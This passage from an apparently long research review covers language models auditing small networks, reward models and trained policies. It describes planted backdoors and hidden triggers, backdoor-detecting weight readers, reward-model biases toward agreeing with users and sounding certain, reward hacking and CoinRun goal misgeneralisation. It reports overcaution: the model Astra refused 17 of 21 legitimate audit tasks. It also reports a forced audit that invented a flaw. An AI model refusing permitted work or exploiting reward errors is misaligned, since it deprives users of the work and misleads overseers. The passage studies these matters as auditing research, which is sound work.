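| 1,217 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | not tested |
| 2,817 | not tested | not tested | 6 of 6 |
| 3,457 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 12 of 12 |
| 11,009 | not tested | not tested | 6 of 6 |
| 38,401 | not tested | not tested | 12 of 12 |

In networks with 353 weights, Astra also found both relationships at half strength without tools. For networks with 3,457 weights and no planted relationship, its surrogates had *R*² values between −0.54 and 0.88. A negative value means the surrogate's predictions were less accurate than predicting the average for every patient.

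Astra's replies explain what went wrong. It could not carry out by hand the calculations it had planned, so it worked out the network's slope for one typical patient, with every laboratory value at 5, and assumed the same slope everywhere. The slopes were correct, but a straight-line formula can't represent an interaction. Liu and Yang measured the interaction by comparing the log-odds *f*(*l*<sub>5</sub>, *l*<sub>8</sub>) at low and high values:

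$$f(8,8)-f(8,2)-f(2,8)+f(2,2)$$

The planted formula gives about 1.6, and any straight-line formula gives 0.

The calculator was a tool that ran Astra's code on the network. With it, Astra found the relationship in all 39 runs on networks that had one and raised no false alarms in the 21 runs on networks that didn't. In 18 of these 60 runs, the calculator returned only predictions, not weights. Astra did just as well in those runs, and its estimates of the relationship's strength were between 97% and 110% of the network's own. This supports Honnibal's objection, since the calculator made a large difference but Liu and Yang measured no effect from access to the weights.

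Astra did seem to work out the function that very small networks compute. Liu and Yang reordered the hidden units of two 105-weight networks and flipped the signs of the weights into and out of half the units. The flips left the output unchanged because the networks used tanh, for which tanh(−*z*) = −tanh(*z*). Astra read the same relationships from the altered weights, with almost the same strengths.

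They also tested an audit on a 209-weight network trained on data that under-recorded deaths among women farmers over 65, as might happen if families take dying patients home. The network's log-odds for this group were 1.6 too low. With the calculator, Astra identified the group almost exactly in all six runs, including three in which it did not have the weights. Astra raised one false alarm in six runs on a network trained on correct records. A script that searched combinations of conditions found the biased group in under a second using only predictions, but put the age boundary at 70 instead of 65.

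Even an accurate reading of a network's weights can mislead an auditor. Networks trained on data with the *l*<sub>3</sub> threshold also contained interactions between *l*<sub>3</sub> and other laboratory values that were not in the simulation. The same interactions appeared in three networks trained on different resamples of the same patients, so an auditor couldn't have ruled them out by checking whether they recurred.

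### Refusing to audit

Before Liu and Yang changed their instructions, Astra declined 17 of 21 audit and repair tasks. The default instruction was only "Answer the user's request." Astra argued, for example, that nobody can tell whether a group's predicted risk is too low without specifying what to compare it with. This is true, but an auditor can choose a reasonable comparison.

Liu and Yang added one paragraph and left the task prompts unchanged. In it, they told the model that it had one reply and nobody to ask, so it should choose the most defensible option for anything left open, state its choice and continue. If it couldn't meet a request exactly, it should give the closest approximation and say how close it was. After that, Astra declined none of 24 tasks.

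Researchers can easily misread the results if they don't count refusals separately. Under the default instruction, when the prompt did not state a comparison, Astra raised no false alarms in three runs on the unbiased network, because it declined all three.

The new paragraph also caused a strange failure. Liu and Yang asked Astra to raise the log-odds of women farmers over 65 by exactly 1.6 and leave everyone else's unchanged. In all three runs, Astra added 0.8 for every patient. The network's output changes smoothly with age, so it must treat a woman farmer just under 65 almost the same as one just over 65. The error for one of them will therefore be about 0.8 or more. Adding 0.8 everywhere minimizes the largest error but is useless as a repair.

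### A network that should follow four rules

Nusrat and Nusrat gave the auditor a brief along with the weights. Besides following the cap and jaw rules, their radiotherapy networks had to escalate a request if the limit for the spinal cord was lower than the patient's anatomy allowed, or if the request named a body structure missing from the patient's file. Each network had eight numerical inputs, two layers of 16 units and 433 parameters.

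They planted six kinds of flaw, each in three networks. Four were masked rules. Like the jaw rule described earlier, each applied in training only when another rule did too. The fifth was a spinal cord threshold that was off by 3 gray (Gy), the unit of radiation dose. The sixth was a hidden trigger that sent requests with a missing structure to automated planning if the tumour volume was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres.

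Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 audited each network without tools. Its prompt contained the protocol, the input scaling and every weight. The model had to describe any deviation and give the smallest edit that would correct it. A program then tested each claim and edit on about 420,000 requests.

| Planted flaw | Named by Opus | Parameters changed in successful repairs | Found by a simple statistic |
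|---|---|---|---|
| Cap rule masked | 3 of 3 | 3, 3, 39 | 3 of 3 |
| Jaw rule masked | 3 of 3 | 21, 24, 53 | 3 of 3 |
| Cord rule masked | 3 of 3 | 5, 4, 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Missing-structure rule masked | 3 of 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 of 3 |
| Cord threshold shifted by 3 Gy | 3 of 3 | 3, 1, 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Hidden trigger | 1 of 3 | 1 | 0 of 3 |

Opus named the flaw in 16 of the 18 networks. It could not have done this from the protocol alone. When Nusrat and Nusrat withheld the weights, it picked the jaw rule as the most likely problem all three times, and it predicted needless escalations, but the network's actual fault was missed escalations.

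### Reading a shifted threshold from one unit

The cord rule compares the limit in the request, *L*, with the lowest dose that the patient's anatomy allows, *F*. The network should escalate whenever *L* is below *F*. The three shifted networks were trained on labels that called for escalation only when *L* was more than 3 Gy below *F*.

The networks scale each dose by subtracting 50 and dividing by 10. A first-layer unit can compare the two doses by giving them opposite weights, *w* and −*w*. With a bias of *b*, its output is

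$$h = \max\left(0,\; w\,\frac{F-50}{10} - w\,\frac{L-50}{10} + b\right) = \max\left(0,\; \frac{w\,(F-L)}{10} + b\right)$$

For a positive *w*, the unit switches on when

$$F - L > -\frac{10\,b}{w}$$

Suppose *w* is 2 and *b* is −0.52. The unit switches on when the lowest achievable dose exceeds the requested limit by more than −10 × (−0.52) / 2 = 2.6 Gy. If the anatomy allows no less than 47 Gy and the request sets a limit of 45 Gy, the gap is 2 Gy and the sum inside the unit is 2 × 2 / 10 − 0.52 = −0.12. The unit therefore stays off and does not help escalate the request, even though the request is impossible. If *b* were 0, the unit would switch on whenever the limit was below the lowest achievable dose.

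In the real shifted networks, the earliest unit of this kind switched on between 2.5 and 2.7 Gy. In every other network that had one, it switched on at 0.03 Gy or less. The shifted networks' values are slightly under 3 Gy, presumably because the unit's output has to grow a little before it can change the decision. Opus included this calculation in its answers and reported a shift of about 3 Gy in all three networks. Its repairs changed only the biases of one to three units.

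### Simple statistics and a missed flaw

A short program can make the same calculation, and it found all three shifts. Finding the masked rules required a different statistic, the sum over first-layer weights that Goedecke used to draw the games. A network that ignores a rule tends to have weak weights on that rule's inputs. Nusrat and Nusrat picked the rule whose inputs had the weakest weights, which identified the masked rule in all 20 networks they tried, including some larger ones.

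Neither statistic could find the kind of flaw the other detected, and the researchers already knew which flaws they had planted when they chose the two. Opus had to choose what to check on its own. Still, apart from the one trigger, it succeeded only on flaws that show up in single units.

This probably explains why Opus could find a masked rule in networks with 4,801 parameters, while Astra struggled with 3,457 weights. An ignored input is just as visible in a large first layer as in a small one. Opus took less time on the larger networks (4.5 to 7 minutes) than on the small ones with the same flaw (15 to 26 minutes). Liu and Yang's interaction depends on the combined effect of many units, so Astra could not find it by looking at units one at a time.

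Opus also missed a flaw that nobody had planted. When a request's only problem was a missing structure, the four networks from the pilot study, all with a masked jaw rule, sent it to automated planning 24% to 28% of the time. Opus found the masked rule each time but did not mention this other flaw. It may have stopped looking after finding one flaw, as Li and colleagues suspected of SAIA. The later networks had only one planted flaw each, so they can't show whether it did.

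### Clearing a healthy network

A hospital would also want an auditor to recognise a network that has nothing wrong with it. Opus audited five healthy networks, each of which made at most seven errors in over 400,000 test requests. It cleared two without being forced to answer, after 16 and 38 minutes. It ran out of time on the third and, when pressed for a verdict, cleared it but called this "a tentative reading of the weights, not a checked result". When forced to give a verdict on the fourth, Opus reported a flaw that did not exist and proposed an edit that made 2,018 correct decisions wrong. It never reached a verdict on the fifth.

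Technical problems account for some of this. A safety classifier interrupted five of the eight audits of healthy networks, but only one of the 23 audits of networks with a masked rule or a shifted threshold. Clearing a network is also harder. An auditor can show that a network violates its protocol by finding a single broken unit, but to clear one, the auditor must rule out every failure, including those that appear only when several units interact.

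The triggers were difficult for similar reasons. Opus declared one of the three networks with triggers healthy and, when forced to give a verdict on another, blamed the jaw rule. Nusrat and Nusrat note that an attacker can design triggers that no efficient inspection of the weights would reveal.

Querying a network worked about as well as reading its weights and was faster. In a separate test, Opus could send a network up to 150 requests but could not see its weights. It found all four masked rules and the shifted threshold in one network of each kind, and it correctly cleared the one healthy network it received. Each audit took three minutes or less. It found one trigger out of three, though not in the same network as before. An auditor could find such a trigger with only 107 requests by trying tumour volumes at intervals of 3 cubic centimetres, but they would first have to suspect that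 the volume matters.

This protocol can be written as code, so a program can also compare a network's decisions with the correct ones. The program ran all 21 networks in 0.4 seconds, and the error counts separated every flawed network from every healthy one.

### Small repairs with very large weights

Opus repaired all 16 networks in which it had named the flaw, changing a median of three parameters. In the main test, 14 of the repairs introduced no errors, and the other two introduced 2 and 18. Retraining on 200,000 correctly labelled requests took about three seconds and repaired every network, including those with triggers, but it changed nearly all of the 433 parameters. A physicist can read a three-parameter edit, although Nusrat and Nusrat would still rerun the acceptance tests on the repaired network.

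Some of the edits would have been dangerous in use. To build new detectors, Opus wrote weights as large as 20 million. Networks often run in 16-bit arithmetic to save time, and the standard 16-bit format can't represent numbers above 65,504. Every edit by Opus with weights of 100,000 or more failed in this format. The network's score became undefined, and since an undefined score is not above zero, every request went to automated planning, including all those that a physicist should have seen.

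Other attempts at editing went less well. Even with the calculator, Astra's repair of Liu and Yang's biased network changed other patients' log-odds by 0.2 on average, and a simple script did slightly better. *WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark for reading and editing weights, also finds that models can write small control policies from scratch but lack the precision to fix a fault without causing others. Opus may have avoided causing new faults by rewriting parts of the network that were rarely active. In the pilot study, 11 of the 12 units it rewrote had been active on fewer than 3% of requests.

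### Models trained to read weights

Astra and Opus read weights as text, which neither was specifically trained to do. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to take weights directly as input. The networks it read were transformers, the type of network behind language models, with one layer and about 2,000 weights each.

The reader was first trained to predict a target's output from its weights. On one block of the calculation, its accuracy stayed at 45%. The target adds the block's input to the block's result, and a classifier that used only this input would have scored 45.1%. So the reader had itself learned a shortcut, which was to ignore the block's weights. Accuracy reached 99% once ordinary code handled the steps between matrix multiplications, much as a calculator helped Astra.

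Kabra and colleagues trained a reader to audit networks by answering questions such as whether a network has dead units or an unusually strong pathway. They trained it on about 4,400 networks, many with harmless oddities but none with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that forces a particular answer. On 100 new networks, half of which had backdoors of one common type, the reader reached an AUC of 0.93. At the setting that caught 94% of the backdoors, it also flagged 20% of the clean networks.

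They also compared the reader with a hand-written statistic on four types of backdoor:

| Backdoor | Statistic (AUC) | Trained reader (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Designed to evade such statistics | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Trigger that mostly bypasses attention | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Very faint | 0.45 | 0.77 |

The statistic did slightly better than the reader on the backdoor type it suited, but no better than chance on two others. The reader was more consistent, which matters when nobody knows which type to expect. The figures are uncertain because there were only about a dozen networks of each type. The reader detects only signs of a backdoor, so someone would still have to work out what the trigger is and what it does.

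### When the weights are worth having

An auditor who can run code and query a small network freely seems to gain little from also seeing its weights. Liu and Yang point out that a vendor could therefore allow an audit without disclosing its model file. If the weights are available, the auditor should still have a calculator, since a language model without one may use a rough approximation instead.

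Weights are more useful when queries are limited or nobody knows what to try. An auditor can see from the first layer that a network ignores an input, without having to guess which query would expose the fault. This works only if the inputs are named and the brief specifies which should matter. Reading the weights directly also becomes impractical for large networks. A printed parameter takes about ten characters, so a million parameters would take about ten million. The auditor would then need to analyse the weights with code, or compare them with an earlier version of the model and examine only what fine-tuning had changed.

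Formal proofs, like direct edits, need the weights. If the brief is written as code, verification software can prove that a small network follows it or return a request on which the network fails. Nusrat and Nusrat did not test this, but they expect it would do better than Opus on networks of this size. It would also be the best way to confirm that a healthy network follows its brief, although the computation required rises quickly as networks grow.

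## Auditing reward models and trained policies

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, and developers train a language model to give answers that score highly. A bias in the reward model can therefore carry over to any language model trained on its scores.

### How training magnifies a small bias

Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers, each with a record of which one a person preferred. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the scores *r*(*A*) and *r*(*B*) into the probability that *A* is the preferred answer:

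$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

When two answers have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 50% probability of being the one people prefer. A lead of 1 point raises that probability to 73%, and a lead of 2 points raises it to 88%. Training raises the probability for the answers people chose, so any feature that is more common in those answers can raise a score, including stock phrases like the one Ravuru and Srivastava found in RewardBench 2.

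Suppose a reward model gives the longer of two equally good answers an extra 0.1 points. As a judge it is almost fair, since it favours the longer answer with a probability of only 52.5%. But developers train a language model to maximise the score, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the formula for the best solution to this trade-off:

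$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here *π*<sub>ref</sub> is the starting model's probability of giving answer *y* to prompt *x*, and *β* sets how strongly training penalizes drift from the starting model. With *β* = 0.02, the value in their experiment, the extra 0.1 points multiplies the odds of the longer answer by *e*<sup>5</sup>, or about 148. If the two answers were equally likely at first, the trained model gives the longer one 99.3% of the time. Real training usually stops well short of this limit, but it shifts the odds in the same direction.

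Ranking tests can miss the problem. Doubling every score leaves all the rankings unchanged, but under the formula it squares the factor of 148.

### Finding a bias by rewriting answers

An auditor can test a reward model for a suspected bias by editing an answer and checking whether its score changes, much as UNMASK tests a text classifier. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) used language models to propose the biases as well. They tested Skywork-V2-8B, which led RewardBench 2 at the time.

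The researchers wrote a list of 20 topics, such as Python debugging or opinions on political figures, and had a language model generate prompts for each. Six open models answered the prompts, and the reward model scored the answers. A language model then read several answers to the same prompt along with their scores and proposed features that might explain the differences. The researchers didn't mention biases to the language model, because it might then have listed the well-known ones. They also reversed the scores, so that the answers the reward model had scored highest looked like the worst, which encouraged the language model to look for undesirable features.

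For each proposed feature, another language model rewrote answers to include it while changing as little else as possible. A feature counted as a bias if adding it raised the reward model's average score but made the answers worse according to a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The system then generated and tested variations of the most promising candidates. Because the method uses the judge in place of a brief, it would miss any bias the judge shares with the reward model.

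One bias, toward extra spaces between words, came up almost by accident. A sampled answer contained a typing error, so the language model proposed spelling mistakes as a feature. Spelling mistakes lowered the score by 0.40 points on average and repeated words lowered it by 0.76, but extra spaces raised it by 0.91. Triple spaces raised it by 0.41, although the judge almost never preferred the triple-spaced answers.

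The search produced 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. Ten of the 17 passed strict significance tests for both the reward model and the judge on new prompts, with three different models doing the rewriting.

A confirmed description of a reward model's bias can still be too narrow. The system found that, on questions about made-up events, the reward model favoured responses with a short, unsourced quotation from an official. Wang and colleagues suspected that it favoured invented details in general, and tested this. Adding such details raised the score by 2.52 points on average, which corresponds to a 93% preference for the responses containing them, whereas the judge preferred those responses only 16% of the time.

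To see what the search might miss, the researchers planted preferences for three features: opening with a word like "Sure", section headings, and lists. The language model could propose the right feature even when random noise mostly hid its effect on the scores. It did best when many of the sampled answers had the feature and many didn't. This test covered only the first step and used features that a language model would readily think of, so it provides little evidence about how many biases like triple spacing remain undiscovered.

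The rewriting has the same weakness as UNMASK's edits, because the experiments mostly compared rewritten answers with the originals. Using three rewriting models helps, but all three could make the same unintended changes. RATE's method of rewriting twice would be a better control.

### Training a model to explain the scores

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained small language models to explain a reward model's choices. The explainer reads two answers to a prompt, knowing which one scored higher, and proposes mechanisms that might explain the difference. To test a mechanism, another model adds it to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. If the mechanism is correct, the first edit should raise the score and the second should lower it.

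In one example, the prompt was to solve 2*v* − 24 + 26 = 0. One answer gave two steps and the result *v* = 24, while the other just stated that *v* = 4. Both are wrong, since *v* = −1, but the reward model RM-Mistral-7B scored the first answer 4.8 and the second 2.4. The explainer proposed that the first answer scored higher because it included a step-by-step explanation, and this passed both tests. Adding steps to the second answer raised its score by 1.3 points, and removing them from the first lowered its score by 3.6, so the reward model gave credit for showing the working even when the working was wrong.

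The researchers first trained the explainer on explanations that GPT-4o had written for 4,825 pairs of answers. The explainer then proposed several mechanisms for each of 4,000 pairs, and the researchers trained it to favour those that passed both tests. They compared it with GPT-4o and with an older method that chooses from a fixed list of attributes. The table gives the share of mechanisms that passed both tests, with a range for the three sizes of explainer.

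| Reward model | Fixed list | GPT-4o | RewardExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 21% | 36% | 44–48% |
| Skywork (1.7B) | 23% | 35% | 38–41% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 19% | 38% | 43–45% |

Training helped, but more than half of the explainer's mechanisms still failed. The tests are also lenient, because any change in the right direction counts, however small. If edits moved scores up or down at random, a quarter of the mechanisms would pass both tests.

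Some edits also change more than the proposed mechanism. For the prompt "Why can cattle fly?", the explainer proposed that the reward model favours direct answers. The edit added "No—cattle cannot fly" to an answer that had confusingly mentioned cattle's wings, and the score rose by 2.7 points. The new sentence made the answer more direct but also more accurate.

He and colleagues looked for biases in RM-Mistral-7B using 50 pairs it had scored. They kept a mechanism only if the reward model disagreed with the human choice and the mechanism passed both tests. GPT-5.5 combined the results into six candidate biases: padding, polished or technical wording, repeating the user's own details, covering neighbouring topics, sounding more definite, and adding precise-looking uncertainty ranges. These are plausible, but with only 50 pairs and no planted biases, nobody can tell how many others the method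 missed.

They then used the biases they had found to retrain each reward model. For each bias, GPT-4o added it to answers that people had rejected, and the researchers kept the pairs in which the chosen answer was still better. This teaches the reward model that padding, for instance, doesn't make a bad answer good. They mixed these pairs with an equal number of ordinary ones. As a control, they trained another copy on the same total number of ordinary pairs. Each cell below gives the accuracy before training, after ordinary training and after targeted training.

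| Reward model | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2 / 74.8 / 77.8 | 62.6 / 65.1 / 70.4 | 58.6 / 59.4 / 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 / 76.2 / 78.7 | 69.0 / 70.1 / 74.5 | 63.5 / 61.6 / 62.2 |
| Skywork (1.7B) | 76.9 / 77.6 / 78.0 | 75.8 / 76.4 / 76.6 | 70.7 / 71.5 / 70.3 |

RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench test resistance to biases, and JudgeBench tests general ability. On RewardHackBench, ordinary data alone produced at least 60% of the improvement for every model, so without this control the method would have looked at least about twice as effective as it is. The targeted data made more difference on JudgeBiasBench, except for Skywork, which hardly changed.

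### Measuring known biases directly

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models for suspected biases chosen in advance. It used questions with known answers, so it didn't need a language model to judge which answer was better.

To test for length bias, they compared an incorrect answer to a maths problem with a short correct answer and a long correct one. An older reward model, based on DeBERTa, favoured long answers. Several newer ones favoured short answers, and could score a wrong answer above a correct but wordy one. Their developers had selected the training data to avoid rewarding length and seem to have overcorrected. So auditors can't safely assume that other reward models share the preference for padding that He and colleagues found in RM-Mistral-7B.

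All five models penalised uncertainty. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Even among wrong answers, the models favoured those that sounded certain. This agrees with RewardExplainer's finding about definite wording. It need not conflict with the finding about uncertainty ranges, because a precise range can sound expert while "I'm not entirely sure" sounds weak.

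The models also tended to agree with users. Fein and colleagues used only questions that a model could answer correctly without a hint, then had the user suggest a wrong answer. The models favoured the wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time. The models' scores depended too on where an answer appeared in a list of options and, more weakly, on how closely the text resembled the writing of particular language models.

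With access to a reward model's internals, the researchers could remove some of these biases without retraining. For uncertainty, they took the average internal state for hedged answers, subtracted the average for direct answers, and scaled the difference to length 1. This gives a direction *p*. They then removed that direction from every internal state *h* before the model calculated its score:

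$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

Removing the corresponding directions reduced the models' biases for length, uncertainty and position, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by less than a point. It didn't work for agreement with users, because removing that direction also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right, or caused other problems.

Direct measurement gives clearer numbers than an open search, but nothing in this set of tests would have found the triple spaces.

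Checking the preference data can also miss biases, because some come from the language model that the developers started with. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compares two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data, one starting from Gemma and the other from Llama. The researchers had each model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Gemma model scored versions of "Love" highest, and the Llama model scored versions of "Freedom" highest. Across ten reward models, those built on Llama tended to favour words about personal achievement, and those built on Gemma words about relationships. The researchers found the same difference in the original language models. A program can check every possible answer this way only if the answers are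 very short.

### When fixing one bias creates another

Once an auditor has found a bias, the obvious repair is to subtract it from the score. Lamparth and colleagues tested this for length. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a strong reward model and subtracted a penalty for the number of tokens *n*:

$$\tilde{r}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{n(y)}{100}$$

They ran the training four times at each of three penalty strengths.

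| | No penalty (λ = 0) | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The answers got shorter, as intended, but the model also became more confident and less accurate on trivia. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and that benchmark would have thought the repair had worked. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty must have caused both changes.

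Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution. Reward models already tend to penalise hedging, and a length penalty discourages it further in the language model because hedging takes extra words. The experiment doesn't show that this also explains the lower accuracy, since shorter answers might leave less room for reasoning.

They also prove that tests on a fixed set of answers can't distinguish a successful repair from a substitution or an overcorrection, because those answers don't reveal which answers a newly trained model will produce. This holds even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The proof uses four starting models with the same reward model, repair and test data. All the test scores are identical, but training leads to a different outcome for each.

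Lamparth and colleagues tested a length correction that Huang and colleagues published in 2025. Across all prompts, it reduced the average correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. But training compares answers to the same prompt, and in those comparisons the four strongest reward models all favoured shorter answers after the correction. For three of them, the length bias was larger than before.

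The remedy is to train a language model briefly on the repaired scores, or have one generate many answers and keep the highest-scoring, and then measure the results. The checks should cover accuracy and other likely biases, at least length, confidence and agreement with users. None of the 30 published repairs that Lamparth and colleagues reviewed had reported enough to rule out substitution. The improvements from RewardExplainer's targeted training also come from fixed benchmarks, so they don't show what a language model trained on the repaired scores would do. (In a more deliberate version of the problem, researchers have trained a language model to exploit reward-model errors, as a test case for auditors.)

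### The agents that ran past the coin

A policy chooses actions rather than grading answers. Its score in training may reveal little about its goal. The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a video game that generates a new level each time. The player starts on the left, avoids obstacles and enemies, and gets a reward for reaching a coin at the far right.

In work first published in 2021, Jack Koch, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on these levels and then moved the coin. The agents could still jump over obstacles and avoid enemies, but they often ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They had learned a different goal from the intended one. When the researchers put the coin in random places in a small share of the training levels, the agents ignored it much less often.

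In a related experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze. When later given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it usually went to the gem. Its training had not determined whether colour or shape mattered.

### Why behaviour doesn't determine the reward

Even perfect knowledge of an agent's behaviour in its training levels can leave several possible rewards. In 1999, Andrew Ng and colleagues described one general reason, known as potential shaping. Choose any function Φ that gives each state *s* a number, and change the reward for moving from *s* to *s′* by taking action *a* as follows:

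$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The discount *γ* makes later rewards count for less. If Φ is zero where the episode ends, the added terms cancel over the whole episode except for Φ of the starting state. Every route from the same start therefore changes in value by the same amount, so which route is best doesn't change.

Take a row of four squares, *A*, *B*, *C* and *D*. A coin on *D* is worth 7 points and ends the game. Let *γ* be ½, and let Φ be 0 for *A*, 2 for *B*, 6 for *C* and 0 for *D*.

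| Move | Coin reward | Change from shaping | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A* to *B* | 0 | ½ × 2 − 0 = 1 | 1 |
| *B* to *C* | 0 | ½ × 6 − 2 = 1 | 1 |
| *C* to *D* | 7 | ½ × 0 − 6 = −6 | 1 |
| *B* to *A* | 0 | ½ × 0 − 2 = −2 | −2 |
| *C* to *B* | 0 | ½ × 2 − 6 = −5 | −5 |

The original reward gives points only for reaching the coin. The new one gives a point for every step to the right and subtracts points for steps to the left. Going straight from *A* to the coin is worth 7 × ¼ = 1.75 under the original reward and 1 + ½ + ¼ = 1.75 under the new one. Each detour also has the same value under both rewards, so no amount of watching an agent in this corridor could show which reward it was pursuing.

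The difference appears if the coin moves to *A* and the agent starts at *B*. An agent rewarded for reaching the coin goes left, while one still rewarded for each step to the right goes right. If two rewards differ only by potential shaping in every possible level, no test can separate them, but an auditor doesn't need to tell them apart because the same actions are always optimal under both.

### Designing a level that separates two goals

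To tell two goals apart, an auditor should write down what each one predicts and look for a level where the predictions differ. For a CoinRun agent, there are at least three candidates:

| Test level | Get the coin | Keep running right | Reach the end wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin and end wall on the right | right | right | right |
| Coin on the left, end wall on the right | left | right | right |
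| Coin and end wall on the left, open ground on the right | left | right | left |

The second level can show that the agent isn't pursuing the coin, but the third is needed to distinguish between the other two goals. The coin shouldn't be where the agent would run into it by accident. Both routes should be easy, or an agent pursuing the coin might fail to reach it and appear to have a different goal. Repeating the test with the sides swapped also helps, in case the agent just finds one direction easier.

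A general model could help come up with the third column, which is the part that is hard to automate. It could watch recordings of the agent, suggest goals that fit them, and write the code for new levels. A program can then run the agent in those levels and count how often it goes each way.

### Keeping several possible goals in play

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that might explain observed behaviour. More than one reward may fit the same behaviour, and a method that returns only one hides this ambiguity. A Bayesian version instead gives each possible reward a probability and updates it as evidence arrives.

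Suppose an auditor thinks a CoinRun agent's goal is equally likely to be reaching the coin or running right. Both goals produce the same behaviour in the training levels, so after a thousand of those levels the probabilities are still 50% each. Now suppose that in a level with the coin on the left, an agent whose goal is running right goes right 90% of the time, and one whose goal is reaching the coin does so 10% of the time. If the agent goes right in one such level, the probability that its goal is running right rises to 90%. If it goes right in a second, the probability rises to about 99%.

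Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, used this approach on language models that had learned to give less toxic answers. They knew the true reward because they had used it to train the models. The audit compared answers from before and after this training and assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of features *φ* of the answer *o*, with unknown weights *θ*:

$$R_\theta(o) = \theta^\top \varphi(o), \qquad p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto p(\theta) \prod_i \sigma\!\left(\alpha\,\theta^\top\big[\varphi(o_i^+) - \varphi(o_i^-)\big]\right)$$

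In each pair *i* of the data 𝒟, *o*<sup>+</sup> is the answer after training and *o*<sup>−</sup> is the answer before it. The constant *α* controls how strongly a difference in reward affects the choice. The product applies the same Bradley–Terry formula to every pair.

Bou and colleagues divided the pairs into five rounds and started each round from the result of the previous one. The range of plausible weights shrank each time. They then trained the original language model on the inferred reward to see whether it would become less toxic. With the reward from the first round, the model learned to avoid toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit.And....". With the rewards from later rounds, it became about as non-toxic as a model trained on the true reward, and its answers made sense.

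This is a useful check, because a wrong reward can look fine until someone optimises it. But a narrow range of weights doesn't prove that they are right, because if the true reward isn't a weighted sum of the chosen features, more data can narrow the range around the wrong weights. The method was also less successful at recovering a reward for helpfulness, predicting the preferred answer in only about 73% of pairs.

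This study differs from an audit of a game-playing agent in two further ways. Each answer was a single action, so the audit didn't have to deal with potential-based reward shaping across a sequence of moves. The result is also a list of weights, so a person, or perhaps a general model, would still have to put into words what goal they represent.

### A good average from a bad policy

An auditor who finds a faulty policy may also have to judge a repair. *When Aggregate Alignment Misleads* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) studies this in a simulator where a policy sets hotel prices based on the time left before the stay, the rooms left and market conditions. Zhu and Chang wanted to make a simple policy behave more like a benchmark, a fixed set of pricing rules.

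The language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash proposed the repairs. The researchers gave it the differences between the policy's mix of prices and the benchmark's in each of 12 types of situation, but not the benchmark's rules, the benchmark's price in any particular case, or the revenue. The model could only edit a table of prices, and a program checked and scored every edit. For comparison, the researchers tried a search program without a language model and a simple calculation that turned the same differences directly into prices.

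They measured the distance between two mixes of prices by adding up the differences in how often each price *a* occurs:

$$D_1(p,q) = \sum_a |p(a)-q(a)|$$

The result is 0 for identical mixes and 2 for mixes that share no prices. The researchers calculated it for all bookings together, for each simulated booking period, and for the prices each policy would set in situations the benchmark had encountered.

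| Policy | Revenue per available room | Distance overall | Distance per period | Distance in the benchmark's situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 102.75 | 1.153 | 1.153 | 1.153 |
| Simple calculation | 107.90 | 0.485 | 0.685 | 1.108 |
| Search program | 98.91 | 0.214 | 0.766 | 0.328 |
| Language model | 108.47 | 0.266 | 0.609 | 1.197 |
| Benchmark | 108.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The search program matched the benchmark's overall mix of prices best, but its policy earned less than the policy it was supposed to repair. Comparing overall mixes can miss this kind of failure because it ignores when each price applies. If the benchmark charges $100 on quiet nights and $150 on equally many busy ones, a policy that does the reverse has an overall distance of 0.

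After the language model's repair, the policy earned almost as much revenue as the benchmark. However, in the situations the benchmark itself faced, the policy's prices were further from the benchmark's than before the repair. The repair may be acceptable if the goal is to match the benchmark's revenue, but it failed if the policy was meant to follow the benchmark's rules.

Zhu and Chang also checked whether the language model was using the information about each situation by giving it reports with the situations mixed up. These reports looked normal but put the errors in the wrong places. The overall distance was still only 0.294, but revenue fell to 94.30. This control used far fewer attempts than the main run, so their results aren't directly comparable. A non-language search with about as many attempts as the main run reached 99.70. The simple calculation came within 0.57 of the language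 model's revenue, so most of the financial gain didn't require a language model.

### Asking a general model to name the goal

None of these experiments tests whether a general model can watch an agent and name the goal it has learned. Bou and colleagues used a statistical method, and Zhu and Chang gave their language model a report of how the policy differed from the benchmark. Astra recognised games from the weights of the networks that played them, but didn't have to work out whether a network was pursuing the wrong goal within a game.

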